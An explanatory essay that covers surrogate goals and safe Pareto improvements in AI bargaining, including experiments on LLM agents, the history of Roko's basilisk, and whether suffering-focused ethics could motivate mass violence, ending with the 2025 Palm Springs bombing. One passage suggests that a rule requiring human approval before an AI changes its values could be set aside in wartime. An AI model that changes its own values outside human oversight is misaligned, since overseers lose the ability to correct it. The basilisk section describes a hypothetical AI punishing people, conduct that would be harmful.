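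Getting the cost of the sphere right is harder. If making it costs Bob 5 instead of 20, the threshold falls from 1/6 to 1/21. An Alice who gives in one time in ten was safe before, but is now worth threatening because Bob expects 10 − 4.5 = +5.5. If the sphere costs him 50, he expects −5 from threatening it at p = 0.3, so he goes back to threatening her life. Baumann therefore wants surrogate goals to be "threatener-neutral", making threats neither more nor less attractive. But the cost of platinum changes over time, and different extorters face different costs.

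Extorters also know things that the target does not. Baumann calls private information one of two main obstacles in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, and models it mathematically in *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019). Only Bob may know how much killing someone would damage his reputation, or how third parties would react. Alice has to choose her surrogate without this information, so she may set its cost too high for some extorters and too low for others.

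Bob must also believe that she has changed her goals. If he thinks the sphere is a trick, he will threaten her life as before, and she will be no worse off than she was. Once she has adopted the goal, she has a reason to keep quiet about it, since anyone who hears of it can use it against her, so Baumann concludes that it is easier for her to announce the change before she makes it. She may also want to change her goals again, because she now cares about spheres and would like threats to target something else. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who independently considered a similar idea, thought that this instability made it fail. Baumann thinks she could commit to never changing her goals again, though he admits that it is unclear how.

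Surrogate goals are more complicated when several people share a goal. Alice's relatives also want her to live, so a death threat puts pressure on the whole family. If each relative adopts a different surrogate, a threat to make Alice's sphere puts pressure only on her, and Bob may prefer the death threat. The family would have to coordinate their surrogates so that the goals they share stay shared. The same would presumably be true of a large group of people who all want to prevent suffering.

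### Surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, report what they believe are the first experiments in giving a real system a surrogate goal. They chose burning money as the surrogate. In one of their 101 scenarios, a fraudulent company wants David, who owns a restaurant, to buy a listing in its directory. It threatens either to spend a sum spreading rumours about his business or to burn the same sum of its own money. A model with the surrogate goal should be exactly as likely to give in to the second threat as it originally was to the first.

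The team compared four methods. The simplest was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and asked the model to adopt one. Another was fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the desired responses. The other two split the work into three steps, each in a separate context so that the model could not see its earlier reasoning. The model first decided whether a scenario contained a threat to burn money, then translated that threat into the equivalent ordinary threat, and then responded to the translation as though nobody had mentioned surrogate goals. In one of these two methods, the team also fine-tuned the model that did the translating.

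Fine-tuning matched the original behaviour most closely, followed closely by the three-step method, while the plain prompt did far worse. The three-step method had the fewest side effects. On 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn for reasons unrelated to threats, it changed the models' choices by roughly 1% to 5%, compared with about 9% for the fine-tuned models. These results are encouraging for such simple techniques, but GPT-3.5 refused to translate so many threats that the three-step method produced answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

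In early trials, some models seemed inclined never to give in to threats. This would have made the task trivial, so the team wrote prompts that produced more varied behaviour. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, and the team had to instruct them not to. An estimate of p for an AI system may therefore depend more on its instructions than on what it cares about.

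The tests covered only the target's side, so nobody knows whether an extorter would notice the surrogate goal, believe in it and switch to threatening it. The models could only give in or refuse, whereas a real business owner might call the police or run an advertising campaign of his own. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, were also old, and the team did the fine-tuning in April 2024.

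Oesterheld and colleagues also point out that if an agent cares equally about both threats, the extorter has no reason to prefer the harmless one. The agent could be slightly less willing to give in to threats against its original goal, but this would change its behaviour in just the cases where an incompetent extorter overlooks the surrogate goal and the danger is real.

### Safe Pareto improvements

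Surrogate goals are a special case of safe Pareto improvements. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how parties bargain that makes them all better off no matter how they would have bargained without it. Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer developed the formal theory in 2022. The idea is attractive because the parties don't have to agree on what is fair, or even on what would have happened otherwise.

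*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on the game of Chicken, in which two drivers, here called Ana and Ben, head towards each other and each can dare or swerve. In this version, Ben can also concede outright, which is worth 8 to Ana and 0 to him. He would never choose this by himself, because swerving is always better for him.

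Before they play, Ana and Ben sign a binding agreement. Each will secretly write "dare" or "swerve", and the two choices will determine what they do in the real game. If Ana writes "dare" and Ben writes "swerve", Ben concedes and Ana pays him 3, leaving her with 5 and him with 3. If both write "dare", a lottery decides whether they really crash, with probability 5/12, or both swerve. The value of each result is as follows, with Ana's first.

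| What they choose | Original game | Game on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Ana dares, Ben swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Ana swerves, Ben dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each number in the right-hand column is half the number beside it in the middle column, plus 2.5. Halving all the values and adding a constant doesn't change which choice is better for a player, so Ana and Ben have the same reasons to dare or swerve as before, and will be as stubborn on paper as they would have been in the original game. But every outcome is at least as good for both of them, and the worst is much less bad. In a dispute between AI systems, a carried-out threat would replace the crash. DiGiovanni's example is two systems that bargain as toughly as they otherwise would but agree to honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one.

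Ana and Ben need some way to enforce their binding agreement, however, and two hostile powers may have none. They may also disagree about which agreement to sign, because there are often several, each favouring someone different. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested randomly generated two-player games, 50,000 for each size from three to nine options per player. Letting the players pay each other made safe Pareto improvements available much more often, but it tended to make choosing among them harder, because the players could then fight over how to divide the gains.

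Insurance can also encourage larger demands. A driver insured against crashes may drive more aggressively, and an AI system that expects a simulated war may demand more than one that expects a real war. Its opponents would then have reason to refuse the arrangement. DiGiovanni suggests requiring each party to show that its demands are the same as they would have been if the other had not taken part, but each would then have to prove what it would have done in circumstances that never arose. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), he and his colleagues study computer programs that renegotiate when their original demands would lead to a bad result, and they find conditions under which each party would choose such a program for itself. According to DiGiovanni, these conditions include assumptions about how opponents who opt out will behave, and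 he wants to know how much the results depend on them.

Oesterheld has also pointed out that an arrangement may be better for everyone than the default but worse for one party than some other arrangement, and it is not obvious why that party should accept it. Surrogate goals also arguably work only if an agent adopts them before making any other commitments. A seemingly prudent rule that an AI may not change its values without human approval could therefore prevent it from adopting surrogate goals in a war that left no human to ask.

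CLR's *Summer Update 2026* lists safe Pareto improvements as one of its two research streams. CLR does this work largely in public, as it must, because a surrogate goal protects nobody unless extorters know about it. A policy of never giving in to threats must also be public, but an organisation can announce it without saying what it cares about.

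## Roko's basilisk: a banned idea and the evidence that it hurt anyone

In July 2010, a LessWrong user called Roko suggested that a future AI, built to do good, might punish people who had foreseen it and had not done everything they could to help create it. The threat could only influence people who had thought of it, so learning about it would make someone a target. People came to call the idea Roko's basilisk, after the mythical reptile that kills with a glance.

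Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, deleted Roko's post and banned discussion of it for years. But he wrote in 2014 that, as far as he knew, the basilisk does not work and has never harmed anyone in the way Roko described. Most people who have examined the argument agree with him.

### Threats from the future

An ordinary threat works only if it reaches its target. Roko's argument instead relies on acausal reasoning, in which an agent takes account of others even though neither can affect the other, because their decisions are linked in some other way.

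The usual introduction is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $10, and if both defect, each gets $1. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Whatever the other player does, defecting pays more ($15 instead of $10, or $1 instead of $0). In causal decision theory, the standard theory, only the effects of a choice matter, so the rational choice is to defect.

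But if the other player is an exact copy of you, you will both make the same choice. The only possible results are then $10 each or $1 each, so cooperating looks better even though neither copy causes the other to cooperate. Yudkowsky proposed an alternative, timeless decision theory, under which two players can cooperate for this reason if both follow the theory and each knows that the other does. This could work even if they lived centuries apart.

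Roko noticed that the same link might let a later agent, Bob, threaten an earlier one, Alice (not the pair in Baumann's platinum sphere example). Bob is a program that nobody has written yet, but Alice already knows every line of his code and is certain that he will exist. The code makes Bob do things Alice likes if she has left him a large sum of money, and things she hates if she hasn't, so she has a reason to leave him the money even though he has never contacted her. If Bob followed causal decision theory, Alice could see from his code that he would not bother to punish her for a past choice. If he follows timeless decision theory, he may treat his decision and her prediction of it as linked, like the choices of the two copies.

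In Roko's version, humans take Alice's place and a benevolent AI takes Bob's. Yudkowsky had suggested that such an AI should pursue humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought harder. Roko reasoned that this AI would want to exist as soon as possible because it could prevent so many disasters. It might therefore have committed itself to punishing anyone who knew about existential risks but gave less than all their disposable income to reducing them. It would especially target people who had thought about this argument, since they were the most likely to be able to model its reasoning, as Alice models Bob's.

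Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI of this kind. Bensinger (2015) stresses this in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* because many later accounts present the argument as a plea for donations. When another user in the original discussion said such threats would bring a mob with pitchforks to the gates of Yudkowsky's institute, Roko replied that he was on the side of the mob. According to the article *Roko's basilisk* on RationalWiki, a website that often criticises LessWrong, his solution for individuals was to buy a lottery ticket, because they would win in some branch of the quantum universe.

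### Why the threat fails

Once the AI exists, punishing people who didn't help create it would use up resources without changing the past. An ordinary extorter may want a reputation for carrying out threats, but an AI that wanted only to be created already has what it wanted. Yudkowsky called this the most blatant obstacle to the basilisk, but less decisive than it looks. The objection relies on causal decision theory, and most theories that let the two copies cooperate also cast doubt on the objection.

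A second objection is that no human knows enough about the AI. Suppose a tax office announces that it will audit everybody, and taxpayers have no way to find out whether it does. If the announcement alone makes them pay, the office can save money by skipping the audits. The AI would likewise prefer people to believe in the punishment without its having to punish anyone. In Roko's case, the AI did not even make the announcement. The AI's actions can influence people only if their beliefs depend on those actions, as Alice's do because she can read Bob's code. Nobody can read the code of an AI that has not been built. Yudkowsky thought that no one on Earth, including himself, knew enough to set themselves up for this kind of blackmail even if they tried. This objection holds whichever decision theory is correct.

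People also don't know which AI to obey. A commenter on Bensinger's post imagined rival AIs competing for supporters, some of which would offer rewards or ask for less help. One AI might also punish people for helping another. Critics make a similar point about Pascal's wager, the argument that it is prudent to believe in God because belief requires little sacrifice and disbelief might bring eternal punishment. They note that there are many possible gods, and some may punish belief in the others. Beth Singler compares the two arguments in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2018).

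Alice could also refuse. In his first response to Roko, Yudkowsky wrote that the obvious policy was to accept every mutually beneficial acausal trade and ignore every attempt at blackmail. If Bob knows that Alice will ignore him, he has no reason to be the kind of agent that punishes her. A commenter on Bensinger's post objected that humans cannot reliably bind themselves in advance, and that Bob could commit to ignoring Alice's commitment. The reply was that people sometimes give in to ordinary blackmail and sometimes resist it, and that Roko had given no good argument that reason requires them to give in. Nobody has formally proved which decision theories are vulnerable, so the argument that Alice can refuse is less secure than the objection about knowledge.

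Finally, the threat would probably backfire. It is meant to make people build the AI sooner, but Roko reacted by opposing its construction. If most people reacted as he did, an AI with a policy of punishing them would be less likely to exist. An AI that did what humanity would want on reflection would also be unlikely to torture people, and Yudkowsky denied that an AI that did so could be called friendly.

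### The ban and the publicity

Yudkowsky's response, written partly in capital letters, called Roko an idiot. He said he banned the post because he did not want it to give people "horrible nightmares" or give distant superintelligences a motive to carry out blackmail against people who thought about them in enough detail. He doubted that anyone foolish enough to do this knew enough detail, and was not sure he did either. He then deleted the post and its discussion, and kept deleting comments that raised the subject. One user remembers Roko deleting his own account soon afterwards. In October 2015, Bensinger announced that the ban was no longer in effect.

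By then Yudkowsky had explained himself on Reddit. He said he had "very foolishly" yelled at Roko because he was shocked that Roko would believe he had found an idea that would get its readers tortured and promptly post it publicly. He had never thought that Roko's version was right, but he feared that some unknown variant might be. He thought that reading about such ideas could not benefit anyone, so he saw no reason to leave the post up, however unlikely the danger. He said he had also failed to make clear that his anger did not mean he agreed with the argument.

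Some readers doubted this. One commenter on Bensinger's post thought the 2010 response showed that Yudkowsky found the argument plausible and was scared. Yudkowsky did use the phrase "a genuinely dangerous thought" in that response, and he wrote that Roko had potentially given superintelligences more reason to do evil. But he also expressed doubt that anyone knew enough to be in danger, which fits the later account. Another commenter pointed out that anger alone would not explain a ban that lasted for years. A continuing worry about variants of the argument would explain it, and Yudkowsky admits he had that worry.

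The ban made the basilisk famous. Within months, an anonymous editor added a passage to RationalWiki mocking an idea so horrible that LessWrong had to censor it, and the passage grew into a separate article. In 2014, Slate ran a piece by David Auerbach calling it the most terrifying thought experiment of all time, and the webcomic xkcd joked about it. The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* introduced it to readers of celebrity news in 2018. IFLScience's *Roko's Basilisk* still advertises it as a banned thought experiment that readers might regret reading about.

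A researcher who had lived with Roko in Oxford, and who said the post was based on garbled versions of his work, defended Yudkowsky's intentions. He thought learning the idea probably did most people more harm than good. But he concluded that deleting the post had been a mistake, because it led more people to read and think about the idea. Bostrom warns of the same effect, using the example of *Spycatcher*.

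This is only one case, though, and a biased sample, because hardly anyone hears about suppression that works. A commenter on Bensinger's post cited a Reddit forum about technology, where a program deleted every post about Tesla for more than a year before anyone noticed. Yudkowsky's deletion was very conspicuous, since he announced it angrily to people who had already read the post. A private message asking Roko to take it down might well have worked.

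### Should experts refute such ideas?

Yudkowsky finally explained why the basilisk fails in 2014, somewhat reluctantly, because he thought doing so was bad practice. He believed that people with expert knowledge of a possible information hazard should never discuss it, even to explain why a particular version does not work, because someone might find a way to repair it. He said he was holding back further objections in case the ones he gave were flawed.

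The rule has a sound basis. An engineer who publishes why a terrorist's bomb failed to explode helps the next terrorist. A refutation can also bring an idea to people who would never have heard of it, and if the idea has no use, they take on the risk without any benefit.

But most of the rule's benefit is lost once the idea is public, because frightened readers can then find the threat but not the reasons to dismiss it. LessWrong's users were also not allowed to explain the argument on their own site, so outsiders had to reconstruct it. RationalWiki's editors took it to be a way of persuading people to give money, and other websites repeated this. Bensinger notes that none of them cited an example of anyone using it that way. Singler's article had to cite RationalWiki's copy of the original post because LessWrong had deleted it.

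RationalWiki's article *Roko's basilisk* correctly says that neither LessWrong nor Yudkowsky believes in the basilisk, though it adds that they accept almost all of the premises behind it. In *xkcd on the AI box experiment*, a LessWrong discussion from 2014, one user argued that Yudkowsky had little right to complain that people were learning about the idea from RationalWiki when he had censored it on LessWrong. Others said that his best explanation was hard to find in Reddit comments, and that LessWrong needed a calm page in plain language. When Yudkowsky responded to the comic on Reddit, moderators of the xkcd forum removed his comment because they thought it pursued a vendetta against RationalWiki, and later restored an edited version. One reader said that the explanation had cleared things up and should have come years earlier.

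Yudkowsky's belief that the post had no possible benefit is also open to question. LessWrong was one of the main places where people discussed how an AI's goals might go wrong, and Roko claimed to have found a flaw in a goal that Yudkowsky, the site's founder, had proposed. A critic of the ban argued that public discussion would have led people either to refute the claim or to abandon the design. Another person replied that discussing the basilisk put people in danger if it was real, and that Roko could have made his main point in another way. He wanted to show that a utilitarian AI might commit atrocities for the greater good, and an ordinary trolley problem, about whether to kill one person to save several, would have shown that without threatening the reader.

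Yudkowsky's rule makes the most sense for dangers to third parties, where a refutation might help someone who intends harm. It makes less sense when the reader is the one at risk and may need the refutation. The basilisk is almost entirely of the second kind, since by its own logic anyone who repaired the argument would mainly endanger themselves and whoever they told. Silence does little harm if an expert finds such an idea before it spreads, but Slate had covered the basilisk by 2014.

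### The "nervous breakdowns"

The claim that the basilisk drove people to breakdowns comes from a single sentence. Roko wrote in 2010 that one person at the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), who wished to remain anonymous, had worried about the idea so much that they had "terrible nightmares". The nightmares came before the post, so reading it on LessWrong cannot have caused them.

Yudkowsky quoted Roko's sentence at the top of his angry response, and readers can easily mistake the words for his own. A commenter on Bensinger's post did so in 2015, and someone corrected him. Auerbach may have made the same mistake in Slate when he wrote that, according to Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, Roko had already given nightmares to "several LessWrong users" and brought them to the point of breakdown. Roko had described only one person, who had nightmares. The Observer reported a rumour that moderators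 had removed the discussion after a reader had a nervous breakdown.

Later writers relied on these accounts. Grunge's *Roko's Basilisk* cites Slate and says the post caused so much "uproar and stress in users" that Yudkowsky deleted it. *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference*, a blog essay that mocks fears of superintelligence, repeats Auerbach's sentence about breakdowns. By 2021, an online encyclopedia stated that Yudkowsky himself had said the basilisk gave some readers nervous breakdowns. When someone asked about this on LessWrong, users who checked the references could not find him saying so. One of them thought it quite likely that somebody had said something similar in 2010, but did not remember who.

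Another user then contacted the person Roko had apparently meant and posted their reply. The person confirmed that they were the one mentioned in Roko's post. They had at times been anxious about timeless decision theory, acausal blackmail and the possibility of living in a simulation, though not about the basilisk in particular. This happened both before and during their time as a visiting fellow at the institute in 2009 and 2010. They wrote that none of it amounted to a nervous breakdown, that an observer would not have noticed much out of the ordinary, and that it had not been a problem for the last decade or so.

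This is the best evidence available about the case, but it is an anonymous message that someone else passed on more than ten years later. It also doesn't show that the ideas were harmless, since the person had anxiety about closely related ones. Another commenter on Bensinger's post remembered an unnamed person, prone to anxiety and obsession, whom the basilisk had upset badly. This may have been the same person.

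Grunge quotes Roko as wishing very strongly that he had never come across ideas he could use to do himself so much potential harm. He seems to have come to regret the post after talking to Yudkowsky, and he may have been reacting as much to Yudkowsky's alarm as to his own argument. His regret is therefore not independent evidence that the idea is dangerous.

Nobody knows how many other readers the basilisk has distressed. The ban made it hard to ask, and people who were badly frightened may not want to say so on a forum that treats the idea as a joke. Gwern, a long-standing LessWrong user, thought only a few members took it very seriously. He also observed that the people most confident about who it affected did not seem to know anyone affected.

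In a more recent report, from 2025, The New York Times described Ziz LaSota, a blogger associated with a group known as the Zizians, as preoccupied with the basilisk. It quoted a post in which she said she had come to believe that a coalition of unfriendly AIs would torture her if she kept trying to save the world. This is nearly the reverse of Roko's threat, in which a benevolent AI punishes people who do too little. Explaining why Roko's AI would not bother to punish anyone might not have reassured her, because the AIs she feared would have had different motives.

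## Whether suffering-focused ethics could motivate mass violence

Roko worried that a machine built to do good might reason its way to cruelty. Critics of suffering-focused ethics worry similarly that a person whose main goal is to reduce suffering might try to end all life.

The strictest form of negative utilitarianism implies that ending all life would be right in some imaginable cases. But classical utilitarianism has a comparable implication, and a believer in either theory would need several further beliefs before attacking anyone. Very few known attacks have been motivated by suffering-focused ethics. The closest case so far appears to be the 2025 bombing of a fertility clinic in California, which killed only the attacker.

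### The world destruction argument

R. N. Smart (1958), in *Negative Utilitarianism*, imagined a ruler who controls a weapon that can kill the human race instantly and painlessly. If he doesn't use it, some people now alive will certainly suffer before they die. Using it would reduce suffering, so strict negative utilitarianism would make it his duty. Smart called the ruler a "benevolent world-exploder" and expected readers to find the act wicked. He remarked that the example was fanciful, though less so than it would once have been.

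The argument is slightly older than Smart's paper. According to Knutsson (2019), the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius raised it in 1955 against his own view that no amount of good can make up for certain evils.

Smart also applied the argument to ordinary murder. A painless death spares the victim future toothache and illness, so on this theory killing him benefits him. If murder frightened people or left families without an income, the state could control it with a system of licences. Ord adds that anyone who thinks human lives contain more bad than good should admire the health service that saves the fewest people. He also thinks a consistent negative utilitarian would support destroying the world even by violent means, because the violence would cause less suffering than letting everyday life continue. This makes the objection more worrying than Smart's version, because nobody has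 a weapon that could painlessly kill everyone, but many people can get violent weapons.

Whether a suffering-focused view implies that an empty world would be better depends on how much weight it gives to happiness. If happiness counts for nothing, or can never outweigh even a pinprick, then an empty world is better than any world with a pinprick in it. If happiness can outweigh suffering only up to some threshold, an empty world is still better than the real one, because the real world contains torture, which most people who hold this view would place above the threshold. The amounts of happiness and suffering in the future affect the answer only on weak versions of suffering-focused ethics.

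Some philosophers have changed the theory to avoid the conclusion. Häyry (2023), in *Exit Duty Generator*, bases a revised negative utilitarianism on needs instead of pleasure and pain. Others keep the priority of suffering but add other principles. Popper had paired his remarks on suffering with two such principles, that people should tolerate the tolerant and resist tyranny. Smart replied that the reason to resist even a kindly tyrant is that tyranny leads to misery in the long run, and that there is no long run once everybody is dead. His reply works only if the rule against tyranny has no other basis. Someone who thinks it is wrong in itself to decide for everyone else whether they live can reject the ruler's plan without calculating its consequences.

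### Killing everyone and replacing them

Classical utilitarians often cite the world destruction argument as a reason to prefer their own theory, since it counts the happiness that would be lost. Knutsson replies that their theory has a similar problem. It implies that it would be right to kill everyone on Earth and replace them with new beings, perhaps genetically modified animals or sentient machines, if the new beings' lives would contain slightly more happiness on balance. Dale Jamieson described a version of this objection in 1984, but Knutsson says that academic writers have barely mentioned it since, while they continue to cite Smart's objection.

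In the following example the numbers are invented, and the killing itself causes no pain.

| | Future happiness | Future suffering | Happiness minus suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave everyone alive | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Kill everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kill everyone and replace them | 200 | 60 | 140 |

A negative utilitarian counts only suffering. She would kill everyone without replacing them, but if that were impossible she would leave people alone, because replacing them would raise suffering from 40 to 60 in this example. A classical utilitarian weighs happiness against suffering. He would kill and replace everyone, and he would consider an empty Earth the worst of the three results. Each theory therefore forbids the killing that the other requires. The classical utilitarian would replace even people who were already happy, so he doesn't need to be a pessimist.

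Knutsson also argues that the classical utilitarian's killing is the worse of the two. Killing to prevent something bad is among the least objectionable kinds of killing, as when a vet puts down an injured animal or a police officer shoots someone who is about to commit murder. Killing people to create happier ones has no such excuse. But the animal is better off dead and the would-be murderer is threatening somebody, whereas most people in Smart's example want to live and threaten nobody.

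Part of Knutsson's answer is that life on Earth goes badly overall once animals are included. He cites two experts who rated the welfare of American farm animals on a scale from −10 to 10. They gave caged hens −8 and −7 but disagreed about chickens raised for meat, scoring them 3 and −8. He also believes that there is no positive well-being, only the absence of problems, so an empty world would lack nothing of value. He is unsure what more he can say to people who disagree. Readers who enjoy their lives will probably still think that Smart's ruler destroys something valuable.

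Even if Knutsson is right, he has shown only that the world destruction argument gives no reason to prefer classical to negative utilitarianism. Someone who believes in rights can reject both. His reply also offers little reassurance to anyone worried about violence, because it implies that more theories would sometimes approve of killing everyone. In an October 2019 essay, Knutsson (2019) used the parallel between the two theories in a dispute over that year's communication guidelines. Several of the people involved had promoted utilitarian ideas, so he doubted that fear of extremists fully explained why they wanted less pessimistic writing.

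### What a believer would have to think

A moral theory can imply that an act would be right in an imaginary case without giving anyone a reason to do it in a real one. Smart's ruler has a weapon that is certain to work and knows what will happen afterwards, but no real person is in that position. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"* makes this distinction between theoretical and practical implications one of its main objections to Ord's use of the argument.

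Knutsson lists several reasons why killing everyone might not reduce suffering. If only humans died, more wild animals might live and suffer in their place, with nobody able to help them. If all animals died too, creatures that suffer could evolve again. Another civilisation might arise on Earth or come from elsewhere and treat its subjects worse than humans would. An AI that wiped out humanity could create vast numbers of suffering beings as it spread. But human extinction would also stop people from carrying suffering into space. Knutsson doesn't claim to know which of these effects is largest, and a negative utilitarian who is also unsure has no good reason to think an attack would serve her aim.

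Utilitarians also reply that good results usually come from people who follow firm moral rules instead of calculating each time. A sensible utilitarian would then train herself never to consider murder. Knutsson rejects this as an answer to the world destruction argument because the theory would still count the killing as right if it had the best results. He adds that the best disposition might be different for a president or a dictator, who could face a choice with enormous stakes. His objection to the theory seems correct, but a person who really has trained herself never to kill is no danger to others, whatever theory she holds.

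In *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes*, Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019) identify three beliefs that they think make a person who holds all three particularly likely to do harm. They call the combination NNT, for "negative future", "naive consequentialist unilateralism" and "taking ideas seriously".

Dana, an imaginary reader, is a future pessimist, which is what the guidelines mean by "negative future". She is also a naive consequentialist unilateralist, meaning she believes she should always do whatever she estimates will have the best expected results, ignoring common-sense rules and the views of nearly everyone else. And she takes ideas seriously: she treats her stated beliefs as literal guides to action and looks for unconventional ways to act on them.

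Dana would be much less worrying if she lacked any one of these beliefs. A pessimist who respects other people's rights might campaign against factory farming. Someone who takes ideas seriously and expects a good future might give half her income to charity. A naive unilateralist who expects a good future could still do harm, for instance by lying or stealing for a good cause, but would have no motive to end the world.

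Vollmer and colleagues say that the combination greatly increases the risk of harm, though whether harm follows depends partly on a person's other beliefs. They offer no data for "greatly", and there was probably almost none in 2019. The harm they have in mind includes more than killing. A person with these beliefs might quietly obstruct work to prevent human extinction, for example by lobbying against funding for it. This would require no violence or special means, so it is probably more likely than killing, and it is much harder to notice.

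Before Dana attacked anyone, she would need to think that she could succeed and that success would leave less suffering in the world. The reasons Knutsson lists bear on both points. If she really takes ideas seriously, she should take those reasons seriously too, so the third belief can lower the risk of violence as well as raise it. The more frightening reader follows an argument to its dramatic conclusion and stops before reading the objections.

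Critics of negative utilitarianism may make it more likely that a reader comes to see violence as a duty. Ord wrote his essay to talk friends out of the view, partly by telling them that it would support destroying the world. Most readers will take this as a reason to drop the theory, but one who keeps it and believes Ord about its implications will conclude that violence is her duty. She would not conclude this if she accepted the Center for Reducing Suffering's account of those implications instead. According to Ord, lecturers present the same objection in introductory classes, so the idea of destroying the world to end suffering has probably reached far more people through the theory's critics than through its supporters.

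The first element of NNT also means different things under different ethical theories. A classical utilitarian has to believe that misery will outweigh happiness. A strict negative utilitarian needs no such forecast, because on her theory happiness has no value and any future with suffering in it contains more disvalue than value. Vollmer and colleagues say that most researchers who focus on reducing suffering expect the long-term future to be very positive if one goes by the facts alone. If these researchers regard the future as bad, it is because of their values, and better forecasts would not change their minds.

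It matters which belief a writer tries to discourage. Suppose 10,000 people are pessimists, one in 50 of them are also naive unilateralists, and a quarter of those take ideas seriously in the relevant sense. Fifty people then meet all three conditions. Halving the number of pessimists would leave 25, and so would halving the share of naive unilateralists, but the first method means keeping an argument from 5,000 people in order to reach 25 of them. Vollmer and colleagues already discouraged naive unilateralism and did not want to discourage taking ideas seriously, which they consider central to effective altruism, so only pessimism was left for them to address.

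The real figures could be quite different if the beliefs are correlated. People who trust their own reasoning over everyone else's may also tend to act on strange conclusions. In that case, far more than a quarter of the naive unilateralists would hold the third belief.

### Reasons against violence

Suffering-focused writers give different reasons against violence, and these could persuade different people. An appeal to rights will not persuade someone who cares only about results, but showing that violence increases suffering might.

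Vollmer and colleagues think an attempt to cause extinction would very likely fail or backfire, plausibly increasing suffering. An attack that killed many people without causing extinction would immediately cause enormous pain, and the survivors would probably be poorer, more frightened and less inclined to care about strangers or animals. It would also ruin the prospects of everyone else who works to reduce suffering. Vollmer and colleagues expect that AI researchers would shut them out of their work, that donors and recruits would stay away, and that a despised group could achieve nothing. This would be a very large loss for someone who believes that influencing AI development is the best way to prevent s-risks.

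But arguments from backfire depend on an estimate, and a fanatic may be sure that her plan will work. The unilateralist's curse gives her reason to distrust that certainty. When many people can each act alone, the person who most overrates an act is the most likely to carry it out. Suppose a hundred people consider the same drastic act, which would in fact be a disaster, and each has an independent 1% chance of wrongly deciding in its favour. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the fanatic finds that she alone favours an act that 99 well-informed people with the same aim have rejected, she is probably the one who is mistaken. Beckstead (2019), in *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks*, recommends that people who write about the long-term future mention the curse for this reason, together with moral uncertainty and moral trade.

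Moral uncertainty gives Dana a further reason to hesitate. Suppose she is 70% confident in negative utilitarianism and gives much of the remaining 30% to views on which killing everyone would be the worst crime in history. She may also change her mind, as people often do about philosophy, and extinction would make the error impossible to correct. But the suffering that occurs while she thinks is also irreversible, so a determined negative utilitarian will not find this argument decisive. Philosophers also disagree about how to compare stakes across moral theories.

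In a moral trade, people with different values each give up something they care about less in return for something they care about more. Someone worried about suffering might agree never to interfere with efforts to prevent extinction, and in return people who want humanity to flourish might take more precautions against futures full of misery. Trades like this depend on trust, and a single attack could end them. Knutsson says both negative and classical utilitarians have strong tactical reasons to compromise with others.

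He also describes a more exotic version of this argument, based on the reasoning about the two copies in the prisoner's dilemma. The universe may be so large that it contains many agents who think much as Dana does but have different values. If she decides to impose her values by force, that is evidence that they will decide likewise, and some of them will impose things she would hate. This might outweigh whatever she hoped to gain. The argument relies on a disputed decision theory and on guesses about distant beings, so it is unlikely to stop anyone who was not persuaded by the simpler arguments.

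Rights provide a different kind of reason against violence, because a person who respects them doesn't need to work out whether violence would succeed. Both 2019 documents draw a "bright line" around severe and obvious violations of common-sense ethics that involve violence. They consider it highly dubious that such violence could be part of the best plan for reducing s-risks, but they reject it even if it could be. One of Beckstead's examples of crossing the line is robbing a bank at gunpoint to give the money to a noble cause. Shoving someone at a conference is also wrong, but not severe enough to cross it.

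A strict negative utilitarian can treat a rule against killing only as a useful habit. Smart thought that anyone who took negative utilitarianism seriously would have to override such rules, but his conclusion does not apply to people who prioritize reducing suffering and also accept a ban on killing.

### Violent cases

Vollmer and colleagues wrote in 2019 that they knew of no specific instances of wrongful aggression. They were concerned about something that might happen.

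On 17 May 2025, a car bomb exploded outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing one person and wounding four others. TRT World's *One killed as bomb explodes near California reproductive health clinic* quotes Akil Davis, the head of the FBI's Los Angeles office, who called the bombing an intentional act of terrorism and said investigators believed the bomber had chosen the clinic deliberately. The clinic said the explosion had not hurt its staff or damaged the eggs and embryos in its laboratory.

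The next day, the FBI said it was fairly confident that the dead man was Guy Edward Bartkus, 25, and that he had built the bomb. The Greek news report *Επίθεση σε κλινική στην Καλιφόρνια* (ekriti.gr) says that Davis described Bartkus's ideology as "nihilistic", but that Bartkus's motive was still unclear and police were looking for a possible statement claiming responsibility. In June, federal prosecutors charged a second man with supplying chemicals for the bomb and said the two shared antinatalist beliefs. The second man died in custody that month, so the prosecutors' claims were never tested at trial.

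Antinatalism is the view that it is wrong to bring new people into existence. Many antinatalists hold this view because every life contains suffering, so antinatalism overlaps with suffering-focused ethics. Nihilism does not, because someone who literally believes that nothing matters has no reason to prevent suffering. If the prosecutors were right, the attack is evidence that a man with views related to negative utilitarianism was willing to use a bomb.

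The attack fits the world destruction argument badly, however. Damaging one clinic could not noticeably reduce the number of births, let alone end humanity, and it caused suffering immediately. Dana would have rejected it on her own principles. It looks more like an attack on a hated symbol than the result of a calculation about the future. The labels "nihilistic" and "antinatalist" do not point to s-risks either, since s-risks concern far larger and more distant events than the birth of another child.

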